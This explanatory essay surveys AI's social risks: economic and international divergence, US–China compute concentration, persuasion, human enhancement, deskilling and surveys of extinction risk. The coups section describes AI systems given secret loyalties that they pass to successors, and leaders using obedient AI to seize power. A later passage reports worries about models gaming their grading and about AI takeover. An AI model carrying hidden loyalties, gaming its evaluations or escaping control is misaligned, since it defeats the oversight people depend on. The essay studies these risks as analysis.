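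The best evidence against a widening split comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. On average, the agents resolved 14 percent more problems an hour. New and low-skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced hardly improved. If an expert solves three problems an hour and a novice two, a 34 percent gain for the novice reduces the expert's lead from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

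This narrows the gap between people who already have the job, but a company whose novices get a third more done may need fewer of them. So AI could make workers in an occupation more equal while making it harder for young people to enter.

UNDP wants governments to invest in internet connections and skills. That would help people who cannot use AI, but it would not change who owns the machines. It would also do little to help if some people enhanced their minds or bodies far beyond everyone else's.

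### Would poorer countries fall behind?

Poorer countries can catch up with richer ones partly because copying a technology is easier than inventing it. UNDP thinks many lower-income countries have been catching up for much of the past half-century, and fears that AI could end this. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. In 1800, average incomes were almost the same across the world's regions, and life expectancy in most countries was below 40. By 1900, people in the industrial powers were much richer and lived much longer than people elsewhere.

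AI has spread far faster than the steam engine did, reaching 1.2 billion users in three years. Developing countries are still underrepresented among users: they have nearly 70 percent of them, according to UNDP, but more than four fifths of the world's population. In some rich countries, two in three people use AI tools, compared with about 5 percent in many poor ones.

A poor country could gain from AI and still fall behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rich country grows by 2 percent a year and a poor one by 5 percent. The ratio between their incomes then halves in about 24 years. If AI adds 4 points to the rich country's growth and half a point to the poor one's, both grow faster, but the poor country stops catching up. UNDP's estimate that AI could add around 2 points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific is therefore compatible with its warning.

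Automation could also weaken one of poor countries' main attractions for investors, cheap labour. Restrepo's limit on wages, the cost of having a machine do the same work, applies across borders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots at $18 an hour threaten few factory workers in poor countries, but if they could do the same work for under $1, they would remove much of the reason to build factories there.

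There is no good evidence yet that AI has caused divergence. UNDP (2026) reports that the gap in human development between the highest and lowest groups of countries has widened for four consecutive years, but this began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI did not start it. In *The Next Great Divergence*, UNDP's regional chief economist, Schellekens (2025), also recommends humility about forecasts, recalling that Thomas Edison expected films to put an end to books.

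### Leaders and followers

One argument in the literature on digital transformation is that the real danger is a disorganised world community, not machines, because people have no enemies but themselves. In this scenario, states with the strongest science and technology gain hegemony over the others. Fiercer competition, terrorism and local wars follow. Frightened states then close themselves off and concentrate on defence, which undoes much of the economic integration of recent decades.

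The proposed remedy has three steps. Each state would build up its own science and technology. Societies would encourage empathy, creativity and democratic values. Countries would then work together to narrow the technological gap between them, while respecting international law and avoiding monopolies.

This account usefully explains how inequality could turn into fragmentation, which income figures cannot do. But it contains no estimates, and the first step could easily obstruct the third, since states may see a neighbour's new technological strength as a threat. It also relies on the hope that states have learned from colonialism and war.

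Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar (2024), in *The End of History?*, argue that if a superintelligent AI did as it was told and could organise nearly all production, distribution would still have to be settled. They borrow a distinction from the sociologist Anthony Giddens between allocative resources, which give control over things, and authoritative resources, which give control over people. Superintelligent AI could be the ultimate authoritative resource, so whoever controlled it would also decide who received the goods. Sharma and colleagues think oppression would be highly likely if a few people controlled it.

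Sharma and colleagues list "economic convergence" among their keywords but never test whether economies would converge. They are clearer about politics. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 1989 that liberal democracy had become the final form of government. Sharma and colleagues reply that China and several Gulf states have prospered without it, so countries with superintelligent AI might be equally rich and still have very different governments. This goes beyond UNDP's concern, because people in some countries would still have less freedom even if the income gap closed.

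Their remedies are weak. They suggest using formal proofs to help prevent a small group from gaining control of AI. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but it cannot control who writes the specification or gives the orders.

### Computing power as a test case

AI computing power is a good test of the argument about hegemony because researchers can roughly measure it and one state has tried to keep it from another. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates who owns them. *US vs China*, an unofficial website, compares the two countries' investment with the performance of their best models.

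| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72 percent of the world's | About 10 percent |
| AI computing power owned at the end of 2025 | 71 percent, by five companies | Just over 5 percent, by all companies together |
| Computing power of chips from the leading supplier in 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei, with less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total |
| Private investment in AI in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |

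The American lead in AI computing power is growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US takes over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and widens its lead over China"), puts the American share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

These figures have two weaknesses. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar data on Chinese systems as a minimum, because China discloses so little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent computing power from abroad. Neither weakness seems likely to explain a sevenfold gap.

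Everyone outside the two countries shares the remaining 18 percent or so. In May 2025 Epoch AI described Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, as marginal in AI. The countries that host parts of the industry also don't always control them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the supply chain, only one of which is in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four positions, but its companies hold only one.

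The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smuggling has weakened the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, had reached China by the end of 2025, providing roughly a third of the country's computing power. Its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

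Chinese companies have also used chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule meant to close this gap. Since November 19, 2026, the rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

China has put up barriers too. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A coalition of democracies could bring its members closer together but deepen their division from other countries.

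So states are closing themselves off much as argued, but in a different order. The leader restricted trade first, to protect its lead, and its main rival then became more selective about what it bought. The separation is also far from complete. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that American chipmakers get over 5 percent of their equipment and materials from China, which also has some 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Both countries depend on Taiwan, where a single company makes almost all the chips behind leading models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Each side therefore has reason to avoid a complete break, but also to become less dependent.

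The best evidence against hegemony is how close the top American and Chinese models are. By March 2026 the best Chinese model was only 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. Many Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A poor country can therefore use nearly the best AI without developing it.

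However, access to a good model is not enough for economic equality. Two countries with the same model could run very different numbers of AI workers if one had seven times as much computing power. A four-month delay would also become harmful in an intelligence explosion. If AI progressed ten times as fast and followers were still four months behind, the leader would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace.

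### Taking power with fewer people

A large lead could also upset the balance of power inside a country. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre the others. They add that if the functions of the state were automated, someone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

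Having to recruit many people protects against coups, because any recruit might refuse or expose the plot. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of doing so and decides independently. If the coup needs 100 people, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only five people, the chance is 77 percent. These numbers are invented, and real conspirators influence one another.

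Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove it:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they would build into their successors until some of them ran weapons.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

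All three require AI that surpasses the best human experts in the areas that matter for seizing power. Forethought considered this far beyond the systems of 2025. The first two also require armies or governments to have deployed such AI. By late 2026 AI had become very good at hacking, but no army had replaced its soldiers with robots. The threat is therefore more distant than that of cyberattacks, although an intelligence explosion could quickly bring it closer.

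Power over AI is already concentrated. Stanford HAI finds that industry produces over 90 percent of notable models. But some of the companies that develop the best models depend on computers owned by others, which gives the owners some power over them. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, though the share used by OpenAI and Anthropic may grow rapidly.

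Chan and colleagues think that spreading AI more widely could preserve checks on power. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's hacking-capable model, argues that spreading hacking abilities reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. Both can be right, because disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it. A sensible compromise is to give courts, legislatures and independent auditors access to powerful AI without releasing its most dangerous abilities to everyone.

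Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Other safeguards include audits for secret loyalties and AI that follows the law. An AI that refused illegal orders would replace some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide now, as long as nobody could secretly retrain it. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, which is a good reason to introduce them before anyone can seize power.

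### Shared facts and public opinion

People with different values can cooperate if they agree on some basic facts, such as who won an election. AI could make this harder by producing a different argument for every reader at almost no cost. But if most people ask the same few models their questions, their beliefs might instead become more alike, and the companies behind the models would gain a great deal of influence.

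Experiments show that AI can change people's minds, for better or worse. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

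Much therefore depends on who instructs the model, and outsiders often cannot find out what the instructions are. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments should disclose how the AI systems they use are meant to behave. Nobody has yet measured whether AI is reducing the number of facts that a whole society agrees on, so this is the least certain of the four routes.

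Surveys show considerable agreement about AI itself, at least in the United States. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) finds this pattern in all five surveys it compares. It includes a Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

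These results give little support to Jedlička's picture of a society split between people loyal to AI and radicals opposed to it, although a breakdown by party could miss a split between those who profit from AI and those who lose work to it. The results also don't show what remedies people would accept. Two voters who both think AI is moving too fast may disagree about whether the government should slow it down, or whether the country should do so if China does not.

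The differences between regions are larger. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, finds people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This could make global rules harder to negotiate, because a limit that reassures voters in one region may strike people in another as an attempt to stop them from catching up.

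## What if some humans were enhanced far beyond the rest?

Societies can split over income, power or belief even when their members have similar abilities. If some people became far more able than everyone else, a split would be harder to repair, because the stronger group might no longer need the weaker one. "Hyperdevelopment" has no settled definition, but here it means a biological or technical increase in some people's abilities large enough to end the rough equality of human beings. Nothing available in 2026 does this. Embryo selection has small effects, brain implants mainly restore lost abilities, and almost anyone can use an AI assistant.

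The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described this rough equality in *Leviathan* (1651). People differ in strength and intelligence, he wrote, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a trick or by joining forces with others. By that standard, enhanced people would be hyperdeveloped only if they were so capable that others could neither threaten them nor offer them anything they needed, which would take more than a few extra IQ points.

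Transhumanism and "cyborgization" are related but broader ideas. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and many of its supporters want this for everybody. Cyborgization is the merging of human bodies with machines. Agapova, Dyuzhikov and Plotnikova (2026), in *The Specifics and Risks of Technological Singularity in a Digital Society*, expect the singularity to intensify this merging. They think it could produce a new social ranking based on what people achieve after a high-tech upgrade. They do not estimate how large the upgrade would be or how many people would get it, and the threat depends on both. For example, if everyone received the same implant, cyborgization would be complete, but nobody would be hyperdeveloped compared with the rest.

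Lazareva (2018), in *On the Threshold of Technological Singularity*, also asks whether people who modified their bodies would form a new upper layer of society, but points out that pacemakers, hearing aids and artificial lenses are already routine. Their users have not become an elite, since these devices mostly restore ordinary ability.

Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence involve enhancing humans. He called one of them, a close link between people and computers, "intelligence amplification" and thought it might be easier than building a superhuman machine from scratch.

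### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A company can read an embryo's DNA from a few cells and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents can then pick the embryo with the best score. Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus offer such selection (Live Science, 2026). Parents are paying up to $50,000 for services that include a promise to screen for IQ, according to a newspaper report quoted by UC Davis Letters & Science Magazine.

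The expected gain is the average best of n draws times the spread of predicted scores among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. If a score explains 5 percent of the variance in IQ across the population, only half of that variance lies between siblings, because they have the same parents. Siblings' predicted IQs therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.05/2), or about 2.4 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

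1.54 × 15 × √(0.05/2) ≈ 3.7 IQ points

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) checked this kind of calculation on embryos simulated from the DNA of 919 young Greek men. The genetic score it used explained 4.3 percent of the variance in IQ, and picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points. A typical IVF cycle yields only about five usable embryos, which lowers the gain to about 2.5 points.

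The table applies the formula to better scores and larger numbers of embryos.

| Variance in IQ that the score explains | Gain from best of 5 | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.8 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 14 percent | 4.6 | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| 19 percent | 5.4 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| 33 percent | 7.1 | 9.4 | 19.8 |

Researchers disagree about which row is realistic. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* treats 14 percent as the most the usual kind of score could explain, which gives a gain of about 6 points. For comparison, a person's IQ result changes by 8 points on average between two tests a month apart. Gwern's *Embryo selection*, based on older data, put the limit at 33 percent or more.

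Nucleus, which presented a new model in September 2026, claims about 19 percent. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company predicts a difference of 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos. It puts the gain over an average embryo, which is what parents could expect without selection, at 7.2 points. The formula gives almost exactly that gain for 19 percent, so the dispute is about how good the score is.

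Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, but nobody has followed children born from selected embryos into adulthood. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening yet, even for disease risk, and says that selecting for intelligence falls outside reproductive medicine.

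Parents also can't count on the average gain for any one child. Karavani and colleagues consider an optimistic case where parents of average IQ use a genetic score that explains 15 percent of the variance in IQ to choose among ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is about 106, but the chance that it will be below 100 is still roughly one in four. The same team also studied height in large families with grown children, and they report in Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* that the child with the best score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. They also warn that selecting for IQ could unintentionally raise the risk of anorexia and autism.

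Embryo selection is also very slow compared with AI. A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would turn 18 in 2045, the year Kurzweil picked for the singularity. On Chan and colleagues' trend, AI would handle research projects of several months by mid-2028, before the child's first birthday. Even if that forecast is ten years too early, AI would reach that point before the child was a teenager.

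Much larger gains would need a different method. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss making eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combining them into new embryos, and selecting again. Five such generations in the laboratory might raise IQ by up to 65 points, if scientists could predict intelligence from DNA far better than they can now. That might count as hyperdevelopment, but no clinic can do it. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight considers making eggs from ordinary body cells a priority, because it would give parents many more embryos to choose from. Children born this way would still take two decades to grow up.

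### Gene editing, brain implants and AI assistants

Gene editing could go further than selection because it can add variants that neither parent has. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, and a court sent him to prison the following year. He had targeted a single gene, hoping to protect the children against HIV. Intelligence is much harder to edit, since thousands of variants each influence it very slightly.

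Suppose, with invented numbers, that each genetic edit adds 0.2 IQ points and has a 1 percent chance of doing serious harm. A gain of 15 points would take 75 edits, and the chance that none did serious harm would be 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47 percent. Few parents would accept that risk. Anomaly, whose company sells embryo selection, thinks editing many genes at once may be quite a few years away.

Brain–computer interfaces read signals from the brain and turn them into text or cursor movements. Neuralink, which Agapova and colleagues give as an example, had implanted its device in 12 people with severe paralysis by September 2025. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Francis Willett and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly but produced 62 words a minute with another implant, compared with about 160 in normal conversation. Such an implant greatly helps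 someone who has lost her voice, but a healthy person would be risking brain surgery to communicate more slowly than by talking.

Forecasts about machines in the body have a poor record. In 2018 Lazareva repeated Kurzweil's prediction that by 2020 tiny devices would easily enter the body to treat and improve it. Nobody has built the proposed robotic blood cells that would let a person stay underwater for four hours without breathing.

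AI assistants already make a large difference to many people's work, without surgery. But they hardly fit the definition of hyperdevelopment while most people can use nearly the best ones, and users can lose the abilities they gain if a company raises the price or withdraws the service. If a few people kept the most capable AI for themselves, as in one of Forethought's routes to a coup, they could pull far ahead of everyone else within months, faster than any biological method would allow.

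### Would enhancement create a hereditary elite?

Genetic enhancement worries many people more than other advantages because children can inherit it. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot buy. ASRM adds that insurance does not cover polygenic screening, so only people who can afford it have access.

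How far such families would pull ahead depends largely on whom their children marry. Suppose that every generation of a family selects embryos and gains 3.7 IQ points. If the children always have children with unselected partners, each generation passes on only half of its lead, so the family's advantage never exceeds 3.7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 7.4 points. If they always choose partners from equally selected families, the lead grows by 3.7 points each generation and reaches 30 points after about eight generations, or more than two centuries. A genetic elite would therefore have to marry within its own group for many generations to pull far ahead, unless the technology improved a great deal.

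Small average gains matter more at the extremes. Raising a group's average IQ by 3.7 points would roughly double its share of people above 145, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 360. This could help families who paid for selection win more places at the most competitive universities long before anyone was superhuman.

Money already gives rich families larger advantages than embryo selection does. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Herasight says most people gain one to four years of healthy life from choosing embryos by its longevity index. In *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States* (2016), Raj Chetty and colleagues found that the richest 1 percent of American men lived 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1 percent.

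Enhancing some people could also force others to follow. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that screening companies press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. This pressure is most wasteful where success depends on rank. If selection made every child 3 centimetres taller, nobody would stand out more than before, but every parent would have paid for IVF and every mother would have gone through an invasive procedure. Intelligence is partly different, because a cleverer population might cure more diseases. Yet the number of places at a famous university would stay the same, and parents who objected to selection might still feel they had to use it.

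The threat to equal rights is more philosophical. Fukuyama, whose pessimism Agapova and colleagues cite, warned in 2004 that equality might be the first victim of transhumanism. If equal rights rest on a nature that all humans share, people who altered that nature might claim greater rights. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that moral status works more like a threshold. Anyone who can reason and respond to reasons well enough has full status, and reasoning better doesn't add to it. Voting already works this way, since a Nobel laureate gets one vote like everyone else.

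Buchanan argues well against the idea that enhanced people would deserve to rule, but they might take power anyway. As in gradual disempowerment, an elite that no longer needed other people could ignore their legal rights without repealing them. Embryo selection would take generations to produce such an elite, if it ever did, but owners of very capable AI might become one without any enhancement.

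### Could enhancement help people keep pace with AI?

Some supporters see enhancement as a defence against AI that might otherwise outgrow people's ability to understand and correct it. Elon Musk, a co-founder of Neuralink, has said the company's long-term aim is a kind of symbiosis with AI. Enhanced researchers might find ways of controlling AI that today's researchers have missed. An enhanced person would also begin with human motives, whereas nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI the right aims.

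The main objection is timing. Selected embryos would need 25 to 30 years to become experienced researchers, so they could help only if the temporary AI slowdown that Growiec favours lasted that long. Brain implants could arrive sooner, but a faster connection to a computer would not by itself make the brain think faster. As the AI improved, the person would increasingly limit what the two could do together. Something similar happened in chess, where for some years a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then programs became so strong that human advice rarely helped.

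Enhanced people could also pose a threat even if they kept human motives. Vinge warned that evolution has left people inclined to see competition as deadly, which would be a dangerous trait in someone with superhuman powers. An implant connected to an AI could give its maker or a hacker some influence over the user's thoughts. Enhanced researchers might use their talents to make AI more capable instead of safer.

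Enhancement is therefore most promising as a defence if AI develops slowly, which is also when people need it least. Even modest gains across many researchers could be useful given several decades, but they would come too late if an intelligence explosion began within a few years.

### Does reliance on AI weaken human skill?

Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?*, worry about the opposite, that people will become less capable as they leave their thinking to machines. One mechanism they describe is cognitive offloading, in which people stop storing or working out what a device can supply, for example by remembering where to find a fact instead of the fact itself. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own judgement was better.

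A large school experiment shows how offloading work to AI can harm learning. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey practising mathematics. One group used an ordinary chatbot, a second used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help instead of answers, and a third had only their books and notes. During practice, the first group did 48 percent better than the third, and the second did 127 percent better. In a later exam without AI, the first group did 17 percent worse than the third, while the second did about as well as the third.

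Adults can miss out on learning in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Developers who asked the AI to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

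Experts may lose skills they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. After they began using AI for some examinations, they found one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it. The fall is worrying, but the study was not randomised, so differences between the two sets of patients could explain part of it.

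Automation bias can affect experts even if their skills are intact. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes may therefore be much less safe than it seems.

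Terziyan and colleagues conclude that human cognitive skills are already declining, though they acknowledge elsewhere that an overall decline is not inevitable. Their conclusion goes beyond this evidence, because the experiments cover particular tasks over hours to months. Terziyan and colleagues also cite a survey in which frequent AI users did worse on critical thinking tests, but people who find critical thinking difficult may simply use AI more. Some losses are also harmless, such as most people's loss of skill in mental arithmetic.

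The loss is dangerous when people still have to check AI's work or take over when it fails. The results for the Turkish pupils who received hints suggest that better design can prevent much of the harm, and professionals could also practise regularly without AI. But both take time, and an employer who wants work done quickly may see no reason to pay for them until the AI makes a mistake that nobody can spot.

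## How do researchers estimate these risks?

Researchers can measure lost skill by testing doctors and pupils. They cannot run an experiment on a technological singularity, so they ask people for probabilities, write scenarios, work out what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, or look for early signs in current data. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe range from below 1 percent to above 50 percent. These estimates show what informed people believe but are weak evidence of how large the risk is.

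### An event with no precedent

AI has never caused human extinction, so researchers can't calculate a base rate from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. Their estimates depend on which past events they consider similar, and no data can settle which comparison is better. The risk looks low if AI is compared with electricity or the steam engine, since no such technology has ended humanity, but higher if it is compared with the arrival of a more capable species, since humans have wiped out many other animals.

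Forecasters of AI catastrophe get almost no feedback on their accuracy, whereas weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training is teaching models to game the grading. His warning is one expert's judgment and gives no numerical probability, but it does specify a time frame.

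Even so, three years without a takeover would teach people little about the risk. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks the risk over those years is equally likely to be 30 percent or 1 percent. If no takeover happens, the chance that 30 percent was right falls only from 50 to 41 percent. A takeover would settle the question, but perhaps too late for anyone to use the answer.

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years. The estimates are hard to compare because Irving's has no stated deadline and Williams's applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

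### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey of thousands of researchers is less likely to reflect the views of a few unusual people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey sent to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, 2,778 of them (about 15 percent) answered. Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all respondents also estimated the chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly.

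| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5 percent | 16.2 percent |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5 percent | 14.4 percent |
| The long-run effect of such AI is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 2,704 | 5 percent | 9 percent |

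The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The medians are also inconsistent with one another. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median is twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same gap, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps people find an outcome more believable when it comes with a specific cause.

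Wording changed the answers about timing even more. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that they could do so for every *occupation* by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents for the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year, and others for the year in which the chance would reach a given level. For the task milestone, the 50 percent date was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second.

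At least one of the survey's forecasts has already failed badly. The researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as those that carry a Millennium Prize. In November 2026, about three years after the survey, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). This error does not mean that the researchers underestimated the risk of extinction, but it is a reason not to rely on their dates.

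AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds well to the common objection that worried people are more likely to answer such a survey. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. It is less clear what respondents had in mind, because the questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment and some wrote about outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the FAQ.

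Selection has a much larger effect in smaller surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before the event began. AI researchers had given an estimate of 16.2 percent on the question from which this one was adapted. The gap reflects both the people and the wording, since the audience had chosen to attend and the new version added the word "unimpeded".

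In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the original question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for human researchers. The models probably learned their answers from human writing, including the published surveys, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Kauk warns that people who ask an AI about the risk may hear a consensus that does not exist among experts.

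### Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly over a few months or years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent, and superforecasters put it roughly ten times lower.

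Superforecasters probably tend to start from how rarely predicted catastrophes happen, while AI experts start from a mechanism that could cause one and ask what would stop it. The first approach is limited because past false alarms are weak evidence about a new kind of machine, and the second because a convincing mechanism may fail for reasons nobody considered. Forecasters with a good record on questions that resolve within a year may also be less accurate about the year 2100.

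Experts also disagree among themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research are the least worried. The survey cannot show whether learning about the arguments makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to learn about them.

Estimates of tiny probabilities are especially sensitive to the wording of the question. In a related study, the tournament's organisers gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of graduates who saw the ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once. It also doubts that someone who meant 0.0001 percent would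 write 5 percent instead of 0 or 1. These are fair defences of the AI researchers' median, but the experiment suggests that many people have no stable estimate in mind.

Researchers also let experts see one another's reasoning. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. The 272 experts considered 24 risks. They gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards.

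The experts were estimating a different event from the one given a 3 percent chance by 2100, so their figure is less alarming than it sounds by comparison. They could call harm catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. One very bad cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without endangering civilisation. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Readers also can't add up the 24 risks, because many overlap and one disaster could involve several of them.

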